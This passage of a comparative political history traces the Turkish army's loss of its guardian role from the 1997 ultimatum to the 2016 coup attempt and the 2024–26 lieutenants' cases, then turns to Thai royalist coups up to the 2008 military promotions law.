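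The army's commitment to Westernisation may partly explain why it handed power back. Heper's *The European Union, the Turkish Military and Democracy* describes the army as both an agent and a product of Westernisation. Officers who wanted Turkey to be a Western country would have found it hard to defend permanent military rule, since its Western allies mostly had elected governments. The three juntas or commands also promised or allowed elections from the start, and in 1961 and 1983 officers let politicians they distrusted take office.

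Esen rejects this account for the 1960s and early 1970s. He argues that the purge of the fourteen, İnönü's bargaining with Gürsel and the failure of Aydemir's revolts did more to restore civilian rule than any shared belief. In 1971 the commanders chose a memorandum over direct rule because they feared a fight between left-wing and right-wing officers.

For 1960–63 the record clearly supports Esen. An army with a common commitment to civilian rule would not have produced a purge, an ultimatum to its own junta and two revolts in three years. But divisions alone cannot explain why the army withdrew. In Brazil in 1965 a divided army stayed in power because the faction willing to revolt wanted to keep power. In Turkey the faction that preferred civilian government won, so its preferences mattered. Esen argues that most of the moderates were not really democrats, and wanted to set the rules and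 then watch politicians from outside government. The Çankaya Protocol and Sunay's remark to Aydemir both support this.

Citizens also lost rights under the cabinets of 1971–73, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the commanders were strongly attached to democracy. Heper and Güney's reading can still explain why the commanders did not abolish elections, but fear of splitting the army explains it equally well.

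The withdrawal of 1983 is the best evidence for the view that the army gave up power voluntarily, and Esen's study does not cover it. Evren's junta was united, no colonels threatened it, and it had banned the politicians who might have bargained with it. European governments pressed for elections, but the junta kept roughly to its own timetable and seems to have left willingly.

The commanders did not necessarily hand back power out of respect for voters' choices. Evren told a crowd that sovereignty belonged to the nation and that they should throw out any government they disliked, but he added, "This country is not without a master." Kemal noted in MERIP that people were in prison for mild protests at the time. In Evren's idea of democracy, there could be elections, but the army decided which parties and leaders could take part. The commanders gave up fairly little by handing over the cabinet,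 since the constitution gave Evren the presidency and gave them a majority over the ministers on the council.

The measures that politicians and generals took against the colonels in the 1960s had made such an arrangement easier. Better pay, a general as president and regular meetings with ministers all gave officers reasons to obey their superiors. Esen concludes that these measures reduced the chance of another coup by junior officers but did little to prevent one by the high command. The interventions of 1971 and 1980 both came from the top, and after 1983 the commanders could put pressure on a government through the council without deploying tanks.

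## Turkey since 1997: government by ultimatum and the end of army guardianship

In 1997 the commanders used the National Security Council to force an Islamist prime minister out of office, without closing parliament or taking over any ministries. Ten years later they tried to stop another politician with an Islamist past from becoming president, and the government responded by calling an election, which it won. The army then lost most of its legal powers, and hundreds of officers went to prison on forged evidence. A coup attempt in July 2016 failed overnight. By 2026 the president controlled senior appointments, and the army had expelled five lieutenants after they took an unauthorised oath to defend the secular republic.

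### The ultimatum of 28 February 1997

Necmettin Erbakan's Islamist Welfare Party came first in the election of December 1995 with only 21 percent of the vote. He became prime minister in June 1996 in coalition with Tansu Çiller's centre-right True Path Party. Barrett (2019), in *The Changing Political Role of the Turkish Military*, notes that one of Welfare's goals was an "Islamic order". She also reports a suggestion that the generals had helped create this opponent. The junta of 1980 had made religious lessons compulsory in schools, believing that young people without religion would turn to communism or fascism.

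In January 1997 Erbakan gave a dinner for the leaders of religious orders, which angered the generals. At the end of the month, the Welfare mayor of Sincan, a town near Ankara, held a rally where the Iranian ambassador spoke. On 4 February the army drove tanks through the town.

The council met for about nine hours on 28 February, and the commanders obtained from it a list of 18 measures against political Islam. The list called for eight years of unbroken compulsory schooling, which would close the lower grades of the state's religious schools. It also called for tighter control of Koran courses, enforcement of the old laws on religious orders and dress, and a ban on public jobs for officers the army had expelled as Islamists. Because the cabinet had to give priority to the council's decisions, the ultimatum took a lawful form. According to Barrett, the council in practice decided by consensus,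 and the commanders' influence came more from the civilian members' deference than from the commanders' number of votes.

Erbakan signed the measures on 5 March but delayed carrying them out. The general staff had set up a unit called the West Working Group to gather information on Islamists. The general staff now invited judges, prosecutors, journalists and academics to briefings on the danger Islamists posed, and circulated the names of companies it suspected of financing them. In May the chief prosecutor asked the Constitutional Court to close the Welfare Party.

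The coalition depended on True Path's deputies, and the army, the press and business groups pressured them to abandon it. Two True Path ministers resigned in April and other deputies left the party. Erbakan resigned on 18 June, hoping that Çiller would become prime minister and keep the coalition together. President Süleyman Demirel, whom the army had removed from office in 1971 and 1980, instead chose Mesut Yılmaz, the leader of the Motherland Party. Yılmaz's government passed the schooling law in August. In January 1998 the Constitutional Court closed the Welfare Party and banned Erbakan from politics for five years.

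Erbakan resigned under more pressure than Barrett conveys in writing that he did so willingly. Turks call the episode the "postmodern coup" because civilians did nearly all the visible work. According to *The Rise and Fall of Military Tutelage in Turkey* (Kuru 2012), the political newspapers that supported the intervention sold about two million copies a day, and the two that opposed it sold fewer than 300,000. In 2018 a court in Ankara sentenced 21 people to life in prison for overthrowing Erbakan's government, including İsmail Hakkı Karadayı, who was chief of the general staff during the intervention.

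### Reforms for the European Union, 2001–04

The European Union accepted Turkey as a candidate for membership in December 1999 and required candidates to put their armies under civilian control. In October 2001 parliament amended the constitution to give civilians a majority on the National Security Council and reduce its decisions to recommendations. Bülent Ecevit's coalition, which included secular and nationalist parties, made this change.

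The Justice and Development Party (AKP), founded in 2001 by Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and other former members of Erbakan's movement, won the November 2002 election with 34 percent of the vote. It took almost two-thirds of the seats because most other parties fell below the 10 percent threshold. Until 2003 the secretary-general of the National Security Council was always a general and could give orders to civilian officials. That year the AKP majority removed the council's remaining influence over the bureaucracy and opened the post to civilians. In 2004 parliament abolished the State Security Courts and removed the army's members from the boards that supervised universities and broadcasting.

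The army's usual allies, the secularist CHP and the Doğan and Sabah media groups, supported these reforms for three reasons, according to Kuru. First, about two-thirds of Turks wanted to join the Union, which required some reform of this kind. Second, the army's supervision of politics after 1997 had become unpopular because people associated it with corruption and two economic crises. Third, the reforms were limited, since generals still ran promotions, military schools and military courts. Hilmi Özkök, chief of the general staff from 2002 to 2006, also restrained commanders who wanted to act against the government.

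### The website memorandum of April 2007

Parliament had to choose a new president in 2007, and the AKP nominated its foreign minister, Abdullah Gül. The presidency mattered to the army because the president appointed senior judges and university rectors and could block laws. Secularists also did not want to see a headscarf in Atatürk's palace, and Gül's wife wore one.

Late on 27 April, after the first round of voting, the general staff under Yaşar Büyükanıt posted a statement on its website. The commanders complained about Koran recitation competitions and celebrations of the Prophet's birthday, and described themselves as defenders of secularism. They added that anyone who rejected Atatürk's saying "How happy is he who can say 'I am a Turk'" was an enemy of the republic. Although they did not mention tanks, the statement reminded people of the army's intervention in 1997.

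Erdoğan's government did not resign. Its spokesman replied the next day that the chief of the general staff answered to the prime minister and that such a statement was unacceptable in a democracy. The Constitutional Court helped the army's side on 1 May by ruling that two-thirds of the deputies had to be present for the vote, which let the opposition block Gül by staying away. The government then called an early election. On 22 July the AKP won 47 percent, against 21 percent for the CHP, and in August the new parliament elected Gül.

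The commanders had used much the same method as in 1997, but against a stronger opponent. Erbakan led a coalition whose junior partner could desert him, while Erdoğan had a single-party majority and could call an early election. Some people who shared the army's fears also no longer supported its methods. At mass rallies against the government that spring, many secular demonstrators chanted that they wanted neither religious law nor a coup.

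The courts came close to removing the government a year later. In July 2008 six of the eleven judges on the Constitutional Court voted to close the AKP for anti-secular activities, one fewer than the law required.

### Trials on forged evidence

Until then, prosecutors who pursued generals had usually lost their careers. In 2000 one of them, Sacit Kayasu, indicted Kenan Evren for the coup of 1980, and the council that supervised judges and prosecutors expelled him from the profession. In November 2005 residents of Şemdinli, a mainly Kurdish town, caught two gendarmerie officers fleeing a bookshop that had just been bombed. Büyükanıt, then commander of the land forces, called one of the officers a "good boy". Kuru writes that the council expelled the prosecutor who named Büyükanıt in the indictment and reassigned the judges who had refused to send the case to a military court. Their replacements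 sent it there, and the military court released the officers.

In June 2007 police found grenades in a house in Istanbul. Prosecutors said the weapons belonged to Ergenekon, a secret network of officers and civilians that was preparing the ground for a coup. In January 2010 the newspaper *Taraf* published documents describing Sledgehammer, an alleged 2003 plan to bomb mosques and provoke a crisis as a pretext for seizing power. Police and prosecutors connected to the religious movement of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher who lived in the United States, drove both cases. The government supported them, and Erdoğan called himself the prosecutor of Ergenekon.

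By early 2012 the courts had detained or prosecuted more than 300 officers, including about sixty serving generals and admirals. In July 2011 the chief of the general staff and the commanders of the army, navy and air force had left their posts in protest, and the government replaced them. A court convicted more than 300 defendants in the Sledgehammer case in September 2012. In August 2013 another court sentenced İlker Başbuğ, chief of the general staff from 2008 to 2010, to life in prison in the Ergenekon case.

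Much of the evidence was false. The Sledgehammer files were supposed to date from 2002 and 2003, but some used a typeface and a file format that Microsoft released with Office 2007, and some named companies and hospitals that did not yet have those names. The economists Pınar Doğan, whose father was the main defendant, and Dani Rodrik publicised many of these errors before the verdict.

The courts reconsidered the Sledgehammer and Ergenekon cases only after Erdoğan and the Gülen movement had become enemies. In December 2013 prosecutors whom the government linked to the movement opened corruption investigations into ministers and their families. Erdoğan's advisers began to say that the same people had framed the army. The Constitutional Court ruled in June 2014 that the Sledgehammer trial had been unfair, and a retrial acquitted all 236 remaining defendants in March 2015. In July 2019 a court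 found no proof that an Ergenekon organisation had existed.

These acquittals weaken part of Kuru's account, which he wrote before the verdicts. He took leaks to *Taraf* as a sign that officers opposed to coups were exposing their colleagues' plots, but the best-known leak was a forgery. Some generals may still have considered a coup, since Özkök testified that some commanders discussed acting against the government in 2003 and 2004.

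### The 2010 referendum and the new Article 35

While the trials continued, the government rewrote the rules that had protected officers. In February 2010 it cancelled a protocol that had allowed troops to take over security in cities without a request from the governor. On 12 September, the thirtieth anniversary of Evren's coup, 58 percent of voters approved constitutional amendments. These allowed civilian courts to try officers for plotting coups, barred military courts from trying civilians, and gave officers expelled by the promotions board the right to appeal to a court. The board had expelled 1,665 officers between 1990 and 2009, mostly for alleged Islamism.

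The package also ended the junta's immunity. Evren went on trial in 2012, aged 94, and received a life sentence in 2014. No Turkish court had previously convicted the leader of a successful coup.

Other amendments enlarged the Constitutional Court and the council that supervised judges. Supporters said this would end the hold of a secularist clique that had protected generals and shut down political parties. Critics warned that a new group would take its place, and followers of Gülen did gain great influence over judicial appointments.

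In July 2013 parliament rewrote Article 35, which officers had cited to justify their coups. The new text gives the armed forces the duty of defending the country against foreign threats, maintaining a deterrent and serving on missions that parliament authorises. It no longer mentions guarding the republic. Some officers still attempted a coup three years later.

### The coup attempt of July 2016

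The plotters had planned to begin at three in the morning on 16 July. After an officer warned the intelligence service the afternoon before, the plotters moved the start forward to that evening, when the streets were full and politicians were awake. They blocked the Bosphorus bridges, took the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar, prisoner, and bombed parliament from the air. According to the general staff, 8,651 soldiers took part, about 1.5 percent of the armed forces. The attempt killed 251 people, not counting participants, and injured more than 2,000.

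Shortly after midnight, soldiers made a presenter on state television read a declaration in which a "Peace at Home Council" accused the government of destroying the secular and democratic state. The council took its name from a saying of Atatürk's. Whatever the plotters privately believed, they used the traditional language of a guardian army.

The government blames Gülen and says his followers had spent decades secretly entering the officer corps. Gülen denied ordering the coup and died in the United States in 2024 without facing trial. Several civilians with links to the movement were at the air base from which the plotters directed the attempt, and Akar testified that one of his captors offered to put him in touch with Gülen. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2017 that individual Gülenists had taken part but that the evidence against the movement's leadership was inconclusive.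 Most specialists think Gülenist officers formed the core of the plot. They disagree about how many others joined for different reasons, such as ambition or dislike of Erdoğan.

If so, the earlier trials probably made the attempt easier. They removed secularist officers from senior posts, and some of the officers the government promoted to replace them later joined the coup.

The attempt failed largely because the plotters never convinced other officers that they were winning. Akar refused to sign their declaration, and the commander of the First Army in Istanbul announced that the high command opposed them. Erdoğan left his holiday hotel before commandos arrived to seize him. Minutes after the declaration, he spoke to the country through a journalist's telephone on CNN Türk and asked people to go out into the streets. Mosques repeated the call, and crowds surrounded the tanks. These events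 fit Esen's account of the revolts of the 1960s, in which officers acted on what they expected their colleagues to do.

Civilian elites gave the plotters no help either. All the parties in parliament, including the CHP, condemned the coup that night. CNN Türk belonged to the Doğan group, whose newspapers had supported the 1997 intervention. Politika Akademisi, a Turkish politics site, attributes the public's resistance to memories of earlier coups, especially the brutality that followed the 1980 coup.

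### Purges and a new chain of command

The government declared a state of emergency on 20 July 2016 and kept it for two years. It dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree, many of whom had no visible connection to the coup. Within two weeks it had discharged 149 generals and admirals, more than two-fifths of the total. The defence ministry later counted over 20,000 people expelled from the armed forces. Courts sentenced about 3,000 defendants to life in prison for their part in the attempt.

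Emergency decrees also changed who commanded the army, who taught its officers and who decided their promotions. A constitutional referendum in 2017 and the move to a presidential system in 2018 completed the changes.

| | Before the reforms | Since 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council | Five commanders against four ministers; cabinet gave its decisions priority | Civilian majority; advice only |
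| Promotions board | Fourteen generals and admirals, two civilians | Civilians outnumber the four commanders |
| Chief of the general staff | Answered to the prime minister | Answers to the defence minister |
| Military courts | Tried officers and some civilians | Abolished, except for disciplinary courts and wartime |
| Officer training | Boarding schools and academies under the army | Boarding schools closed; university under the defence ministry |
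| Gendarmerie | Under the general staff for military duties | Under the interior ministry |

The promotions board probably made the largest difference. Kuru notes that each of its members had one vote, so the prime minister and defence minister had only a symbolic role. An officer's career depended on other officers, so an ambitious colonel had little reason to please a politician. Ambitious officers now have reason to do so. Soldiers still serve in government, however. Akar became defence minister in 2018, and Yaşar Güler, another chief of the general staff, succeeded him in 2023.

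### The lieutenants' oath and the courts, 2024–26

On 30 August 2024, after Erdoğan attended the official graduation ceremony at the army's academy in Ankara, a large group of new lieutenants gathered on the parade ground. They crossed their swords, shouted "We are the soldiers of Mustafa Kemal" and recited an oath that the academy had dropped from the ceremony, pledging to defend a secular and democratic Turkey. Erdoğan publicly asked whom the swords were meant for and promised to remove those responsible.

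A disciplinary board of the land forces voted on 16 January 2025 to expel five lieutenants and three of their superiors. The lieutenants included Ebru Eroğlu, who had graduated first in her class. Politika Akademisi reports that the public mostly thought the punishment too harsh, because the lieutenants had not called for an intervention and the academy had used the oath until recently.

The superiors did better in court than the lieutenants. In June 2026 an administrative court in Ankara annulled the expulsion of the battalion commander, Lieutenant Colonel Halit Türkoğlu. According to Habertürk's *TSK'dan ihraç edilen Türkoğlu göreve iade edildi* (2026), the judges found that he had refused the graduates' request to recite the oath and ordered them not to. They thought a pay cut would have been enough punishment for failing to prevent it. The courts also annulled the expulsions of the other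 two commanders, according to *Kılıçlı yemin sonrası ihraç edilen 3 komutan hakkında flaş gelişme* on the civil service news site Memurlar.net.

Four of the lieutenants lost their cases. The fifth, Deniz Demirtaş, won and returned to the army, but the defence ministry appealed and the army expelled him again, according to Cumhuriyet's *Karar verildi* (2026). All five then applied to the Constitutional Court, arguing that they had not had a fair trial. On 6 November 2026 the court declared the application inadmissible. DHA's *AYM, TSK'dan ihraç edilen 5 teğmenin başvurusunu reddetti* reports that the judges thought the dispute fell outside the fair-trial article of the European Convention on Human Rights, so they did not consider whether the proceedings had been fair.

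The lieutenants also face a criminal trial. In September 2025 they complained to prosecutors that members of the disciplinary board had first voted in their favour, then changed their votes under pressure and later received promotions. Prosecutors rejected the complaint for lack of evidence, and board members then accused the lieutenants of slander. In the resulting indictment, prosecutors seek one to four years in prison, according to *TSK'dan ihraç edilen 5 teğmen hakkında iddianame hazırlandı* (2026), a report by Sputnik Türkiye, the Turkish service of a Russian state outlet. Prosecutors say in the indictment that the five admitted having no direct knowledge of any pressure and relied on press reports, a book and the later promotions. The first hearing is due on 9 February 2027.

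Nothing in these cases suggests that the lieutenants were planning a coup. The severe response shows how seriously the government takes even the language of guardianship. The army, which had expelled officers in the 1990s for being too religious, expelled some in 2025 for declaring their loyalty to Atatürk without permission.

### Why the army lost its role

Some scholars credit the three chiefs of the general staff between 2002 and 2010 with deliberately ending the army's supervision of politics. Kuru accepts this only for Özkök. Büyükanıt issued the memorandum of 2007, and Başbuğ defended the army's role until the trials put him on the defensive, so neither seems to have been a willing reformer.

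The European Union's influence explains the first stage better than the later ones. Generals who wanted Turkey to be a Western country could hardly oppose the EU's membership conditions, and secular parties voted for the reforms. But membership talks had largely stalled by the end of 2006, and the army suffered its worst political losses after that. The reforms also did not stop Büyükanıt from issuing his memorandum.

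The AKP's electoral strength was clearly necessary in 2007 but not sufficient. Menderes and Demirel had also won repeated elections, and both fell when the army had enough support from other parts of the elite.

Kuru's explanation centers on the army's civilian allies in the courts, the parties and the press. He argues that this influential elite supported the army because it feared Islamism, Kurdish separatism and communism, and did not trust voters to reject them. The army in turn kept these fears alive to justify its role. During the Cold War, many religious conservatives belonged to this alliance because they feared communism more than they disliked the generals. After communism faded, the army turned on political Islam and lost their support. Conservatives then grew richer through trade, built up their own newspapers and joined liberals who wanted the army out of politics.

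Kuru's argument is close to Stepan's about civilian approval in Brazil, but it also explains why the approval ended. He argues that the army's legal privileges resulted from its political power rather than causing it, since parliament abolished them soon after the army's allies weakened. His press figures support him. By February 2011 the newspapers he classes as pro-army sold about 780,000 copies a day and those critical of the army about 1.7 million, the reverse of the position in 1997.

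The government's growing power also helped to change the balance of opinion that is supposed to explain it. Half of the critical circulation belonged to *Zaman*, the Gülen movement's newspaper, and another fifth to *Sabah*, which had changed sides after a businessman close to the AKP bought it in 2007. The vote for the main secularist parties changed less, from around 30 percent in the 1980s and 1990s to 21 percent in 2007 and 26 percent in 2011. Kuru's alliance explains well why the army could not get its way in 2007, but it explains less of what happened after the AKP had control of the state.

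Purges explain more of the army's decline in the later period. The trials removed the officers most likely to issue another memorandum, and the dismissals after 2016 removed many of those who might have planned another coup. But a government has to be strong already to imprison sixty generals, so purges cannot explain how the decline began. The trials also did not prevent the coup attempt of 2016.

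### Whether the army had been a check on power

Erdoğan has gained far more power since the army's defeat than any prime minister had before it. Voters elected him president directly in 2014. In April 2017, under the state of emergency, 51 percent approved constitutional changes that created an executive presidency and abolished the office of prime minister. In March 2025 the authorities jailed Ekrem İmamoğlu, the mayor of Istanbul and the main opposition candidate for president. Kuru wrote in 2012 that democracy had begun to prevail as the army declined. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political rights, called Turkey partly free through three decades of army supervision and has called it not free since 2018.

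Defenders of the old arrangement conclude that the generals, though their role was undemocratic, had checked elected leaders, and that nothing replaced them. The sequence of events partly supports this. A prime minister who feared the army, the Constitutional Court and the secularist press had to compromise, and Erdoğan did so in his first years in office.

But the army had mostly restrained governments for its own purposes. It intervened against Islamists, the left and Kurdish parties, and rarely to protect citizens from the state. Citizens lost rights under the cabinets of 1971–73 and again under the junta of 1980. Judges who might have limited a powerful president had spent years closing parties and shielding officers, so few AKP voters saw a reason to defend judicial independence in 2010.

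The army's attempts to weaken Erdoğan also helped to create the strong presidency. After the memorandum and the court ruling of 2007 blocked Gül, the AKP proposed that voters elect the president, and 69 percent approved this in a referendum that October. Direct election gave the president a claim to govern that earlier presidents had lacked. The coup attempt of 2016 then gave Erdoğan the emergency powers under which he held the 2017 referendum.

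The objection is more convincing as a criticism of how guardianship ended. Parliament could have removed the army's privileges and left the courts independent, as the reforms of 2001–04 had begun to do. Instead, the government supported trials based on forged documents and later dismissed thousands of judges along with the officers. The army now obeys elected politicians, but the courts and parliament have little power to stop those politicians from misusing it.

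## Thailand from 1932 to 2014: an army that intervenes in the name of the monarchy

Officers helped to end Thailand's absolute monarchy in 1932, but since the late 1950s Thai commanders have justified coups by their loyalty to the king. They removed elected governments in 1991, 2006 and 2014. The king they claimed to serve was alive and could refuse to recognise a coup or, as in 1992, make a general back down, whereas Turkish commanders spoke for Atatürk, who had died in 1938.

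The army allowed an election 13 months after the 1991 coup and 15 months after the 2006 coup. After the 2014 coup it waited almost five years, partly because many officers thought the previous junta had left too soon.

### How the army became the crown's protector

King Chulalongkorn, who reigned from 1868 to 1910, created a standing army to extend his authority over the whole country. It was too weak to fight off the British or French empires, and according to *Asymmetrical Relations* (2023) its basic purpose was to serve the monarchy. Junior officers plotted against royal rule in 1912 and failed. On 24 June 1932 a small group of officers and civil servants, the People's Party, seized power and made the king a constitutional monarch. *The Military and Democratic Backsliding in Thailand* (Panduprasert, 2019) notes that they kept a weakened monarchy partly because such a small group needed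 it to appear legitimate.

For the next 25 years the army was usually stronger than the palace. In October 1933 it defeated royalist troops who had marched on Bangkok. The palace regained some influence after a coup in 1947. But in November 1951, days before King Bhumibol returned from Europe to live in Thailand, the commanders restored an older constitution that gave the palace less power.

Field Marshal Sarit Thanarat changed this relationship after he overthrew the prime minister, Phibun Songkhram, in September 1957. Sarit had played no part in the revolution of 1932 and had not won an election, so he claimed to govern on the king's behalf. He revived royal ceremonies and moved the national day from the anniversary of the revolution to the king's birthday. Kongkirati, in *Thailand*, adds that Sarit also used the monarchy to unite people against communism, with American support. According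 to an article from Air University, the US Air Force's centre for professional education, a prevailing belief in Washington was that Thailand needed strong leadership to fight it.

The king remained the junior partner until October 1973, when students led huge demonstrations against Sarit's successors. Troops fired on the crowds, and the king told the military rulers to leave the country and appointed a judge as prime minister. Many Thais came to see him as a defender of democracy. Three years later, police and right-wing groups massacred students in Bangkok, and the army took power again.

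According to Chambers (2024), *Praetorian Kingdom*, a history of the Thai military, the palace became the senior partner in its relationship with the army between 1976 and 1980, and remained so. The palace tried to control the government installed after the 1976 coup, and officers overthrew that government in 1977. But their leader, General Kriangsak Chomanan, could not last without royal support and resigned in 1980. General Prem Tinsulanonda, who had that support, replaced him and governed for eight years.

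### What a royal endorsement does

The palace has endorsed every successful coup since 1947, but this does not show that it wanted all of them. The 1977 coup removed a royal favourite, the judge Thanin Kraivichien, and the palace accepted a result it could not change. The king soon appointed Thanin to the Privy Council, his body of advisers.

A royal endorsement matters more while a coup's outcome is still in doubt. In April 1981 a group of colonels known as the Young Turks seized Bangkok, but Prem left the city with the royal family and the coup collapsed. In 2006 the king granted the coup leaders an audience, and Panduprasert thinks this persuaded the deposed prime minister to give up any plan to fight back. This fits Esen's account of Turkey, in which officers join the side they expect their colleagues to join. When the king shows his favour publicly, officers can all see at the same time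 which side that is.

One interpretation is that the purpose of Thai coups has changed. On this view, officers staged coups until 1991 mainly for the army's benefit, and royal approval made success more likely. In 2006 and 2014, royalists wanted a coup to protect the monarchy from a popular elected leader, and the army carried it out. The Thai political scientist Chairat Charoensin-o-larn called the new kind a "royalist coup".

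### Network monarchy and the monarchised military

Scholars who study this relationship disagree over how closely the palace and the army work together. The British political scientist Duncan McCargo coined the term "network monarchy" in 2005 for a system in which many people act on the palace's behalf. His definition, which Panduprasert quotes in full, covers the years from 1980 to 2001 and has five parts:

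- The king was the final arbiter of political decisions in a crisis.
- The monarchy was the main source of national legitimacy.
- The king helped to set the national agenda by commenting on public issues, especially in his birthday speeches.
- He intervened in politics mainly through proxies, such as privy councillors and trusted officers.
- His chief proxy, Prem, helped to decide the make-up of coalition governments and monitored military and other promotions.

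By the 1990s, the monarchy's interests worked "largely on auto-pilot", according to McCargo's short summary *Network Monarchy*. In an interview for Nordic Asia Podcast's *Network Monarchy*, he recalls that he had to fetch his own coffee when he taught in Leeds, but his students in Shanghai soon began bringing him a cup without being asked. In the same way, people around a king can guess what will please him and do it, so the lack of a royal order does not show that the palace had no influence.

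Paul Chambers and Napisa Waitoolkiat proposed the term "monarchised military" in 2016 for an army that draws its legitimacy from royal ideology, symbols and rituals, and so depends on the monarchy for much of its influence. In their account, this army belongs to a "parallel state" and is its most important support. The palace leads this parallel state, which has official powers and informal privileges that elected leaders cannot control.

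McCargo's network is wider and looser, and includes judges, doctors, academics and activists. He developed the idea when Thailand had gone almost 15 years without a coup and civilians were the palace's most visible allies. He accepts that the army has become much more important since 2006, but he still sees "clear blue water" between it and the monarchy. Chambers and Waitoolkiat see a lasting partnership between the two, in which the palace is in charge.

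If the army is part of a parallel state, it should rarely act against a government that the palace is content with. But McCargo thinks the palace seemed sympathetic at several points to Yingluck Shinawatra, the prime minister whose government the army overthrew in 2014. This supports his looser account, although the palace may have changed its mind by the time of the coup.

*The Monarchized Military* (2023) treats the ideas as compatible, since Prem linked the palace to the army in both. In *Network Monarchy as Euphoric Couplet*, McCargo (2021) similarly calls the newer terms "rival or complementary". But in *"Ambiguous" Network Monarchy as Problematic Euphoric Couplet*, Nishizaki (2023) objects that McCargo has never properly explained who belongs to the network or how it works. The objection is strong, because if members need no orders and nobody can list them, almost anything a royalist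 does could count as the network's work. An army has known members and is easier to study, but a theory about the army cannot explain the role of the judges, who removed three prime ministers between 2008 and 2014.

### The coup cycle and the number of coups

*Thailand's Royal Democracy in Crisis* (2019) describes a popular account of Thai politics as a "vicious cycle" in which a coup leads to a new constitution and an election, the elected government fails, and the army stages another coup. Observers largely dropped this account between 1992 and 2006, when Thailand seemed to be moving steadily towards democracy, and returned to it after the coups of 2006 and 2014. A lecturer at the army's academy told Panduprasert that cadets know the cycle better than any other academic concept about Thai politics.

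After abolishing the constitution, a modern junta issues an interim charter that lets it govern without an elected parliament. It also gives itself an amnesty, which the juntas of 2006 and 2014 wrote into their interim charters. Thailand has never punished the leaders of a successful coup for carrying it out, unlike Turkey, where a court convicted Kenan Evren in 2014. Failed coups are much more dangerous for their leaders. The government executed General Chalard Hiranyasiri for an attempt in March 1977, seven months before other officers succeeded.

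The cycle describes early coups less well. In 1951, 1958 and 1971, military leaders were already in power and used a coup to get rid of a parliament or constitution that limited them. Kongkirati argues that elections before 1973 were rituals that officers held to legitimise power they had already won by force. Turnout averaged only about 40 percent of eligible voters.

Totals for Thai coups vary widely. The usual list has twelve successful coups from 1932 to 2014. Chambers (2014), writing two months before the 2014 coup, counts more than 30 coups and attempts in *Obstacles to Civilian Control of the Security Sector in Thailand*. Most of the difference is failed attempts. O'Connor (2011), in *Why Thailand's Military Stepped In*, gives 18 successful coups, but 18 is a common total for successes and failures combined, so "successful" is probably a mistake.

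Some events are also hard to classify. In April 1933 the prime minister closed parliament by decree, and in June officers removed him, so 1933 could count once or twice. In April 1948 officers gave a prime minister an ultimatum that forced him to resign, which is an intervention under Taylor's definition but does not appear on the usual list.

### The coup of 1991 and the killings of May 1992

Chatichai Choonhavan became prime minister after the election of 1988 and was the first elected politician to hold the post since 1976. On 23 February 1991 officers arrested him aboard a plane as he was on his way to see the king with General Arthit Kamlang-ek, a former army chief he had chosen as deputy defence minister. The military commanders feared that Arthit would help Chatichai dismiss them.

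The junta gave the public other reasons for the coup, accusing the government of widespread corruption, abuse of power, "parliamentary dictatorship", undermining the military and mishandling threats to the monarchy. No mass movement had called for a coup, but many people in Bangkok thought the government was corrupt and accepted its removal. The king endorsed the junta, which reassured business by appointing a respected former diplomat, Anand Panyarachun, as prime minister.

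The officers kept control of the new constitution, which let them appoint the Senate and allowed someone outside parliament to become prime minister. After the election of March 1992, General Suchinda Kraprayoon, who had led the coup as army chief, became prime minister despite promising not to. Protesters led by a former general, Chamlong Srimuang, filled central Bangkok. In May troops shot at them and killed at least 52 people.

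On 20 May the king summoned Suchinda and Chamlong and rebuked them on television. Suchinda resigned within days. Public anger was so strong that some officers travelled to work in civilian clothes. Parliament then required the prime minister to be one of its elected members, and a new constitution in 1997 created an elected Senate.

The events of 1992 fit Stepan's proposition that civilians may accept a coup but not long military rule. But the army was also divided. Suchinda and his allies had all graduated in Class 5 of the army academy and had taken most of the top posts. Panduprasert reports the view that they had become isolated from other factions and could not count on the whole army to keep them in power.

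### The coup of 2006

Thaksin Shinawatra, a telecommunications billionaire, won the 2001 election with promises of cheap health care and village loans. In 2005 his party won 377 of the 500 seats, the largest victory in Thai history. He used this majority to weaken the bodies meant to check him, and critics accused him of corruption and of disrespect for the king.

Royalists also disliked Thaksin's popularity among the poor, whom the king had long helped through charitable projects. In 2006 the political scientist Anek Laothamatas quoted a man from the north-east who said that royal help with medical treatment could not match Thaksin's scheme, which charged 30 baht a visit.

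The tax-free sale of Thaksin's family company to a Singaporean state investor for about $1.9 billion united his opponents. In February 2006 about 40 organisations formed the People's Alliance for Democracy, whose supporters wore yellow, the king's colour. One of its leaders was Chamlong, who had led the 1992 protests against military rule. At first the alliance asked the king to dismiss Thaksin and appoint a new prime minister, rather than calling for a coup. It cited Article 7 of the constitution, which allowed constitutional custom to settle matters the text did not cover.

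King Bhumibol refused. On 25 April he told senior judges that Article 7 did not let him act as he pleased and that appointing a prime minister would be undemocratic. He asked the courts to resolve the crisis instead. The Constitutional Court then annulled an election that the opposition had boycotted.

On 14 July Prem, by then president of the Privy Council, put on his uniform and told cadets that a government was like a jockey, while "the real owners are the country and the king". The army chief, General Sonthi Boonyaratglin, soon transferred 129 mid-ranking officers, many of them loyal to Thaksin. On 19 September Sonthi's troops took power while Thaksin was in New York.

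Sonthi told foreign diplomats that he had acted against corruption, nepotism, political interference in public institutions, social division and offences to the king. The junta appointed General Surayud Chulanont, a privy councillor, as prime minister. A tribunal dissolved Thaksin's party and banned its leaders from politics for five years, and under a new constitution nearly half of the senators were appointed. But in the December 2007 election, voters chose a party that Thaksin's allies had taken over.

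### The 2008 law on promotions

Before the elected government took office, the junta's legislature passed a law to protect senior officers from it. Until then, the prime minister and defence minister had decided generals' promotions, subject to the king's approval. Thaksin had used this power to make his cousin army chief in 2003 and to give his former classmates command of troops in Bangkok, where most coups succeed or fail.

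The Defence Ministry Administration Act, in force from February 2008, gave the decision to a committee. Its members are the defence minister, any deputy minister, the ministry's permanent secretary (a military officer), the supreme commander and the heads of the army, navy and air force. They vote if they disagree, and the officers outnumber the politicians by at least five to two. A minister who alters the list afterwards breaks the law and can face a case in the Administrative Court.

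The promotions board in Turkey had a similar military majority until the government changed it after 2016. In Thailand the law gave the army one of its most useful reserved powers, because an elected government could not easily replace a hostile army chief. General Prayut Chan-ocha, appointed in 2010 under a government friendly to the army, remained army chief throughout Yingluck's time in office.

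The law also helped one faction stay dominant. Every army chief from 2007 to 2016 came from the Eastern Tigers, officers of the 2nd Infantry Division, which is based east of Bangkok. Their rise began before the law, when General Prawit Wongsuwan became army chief in 2004.

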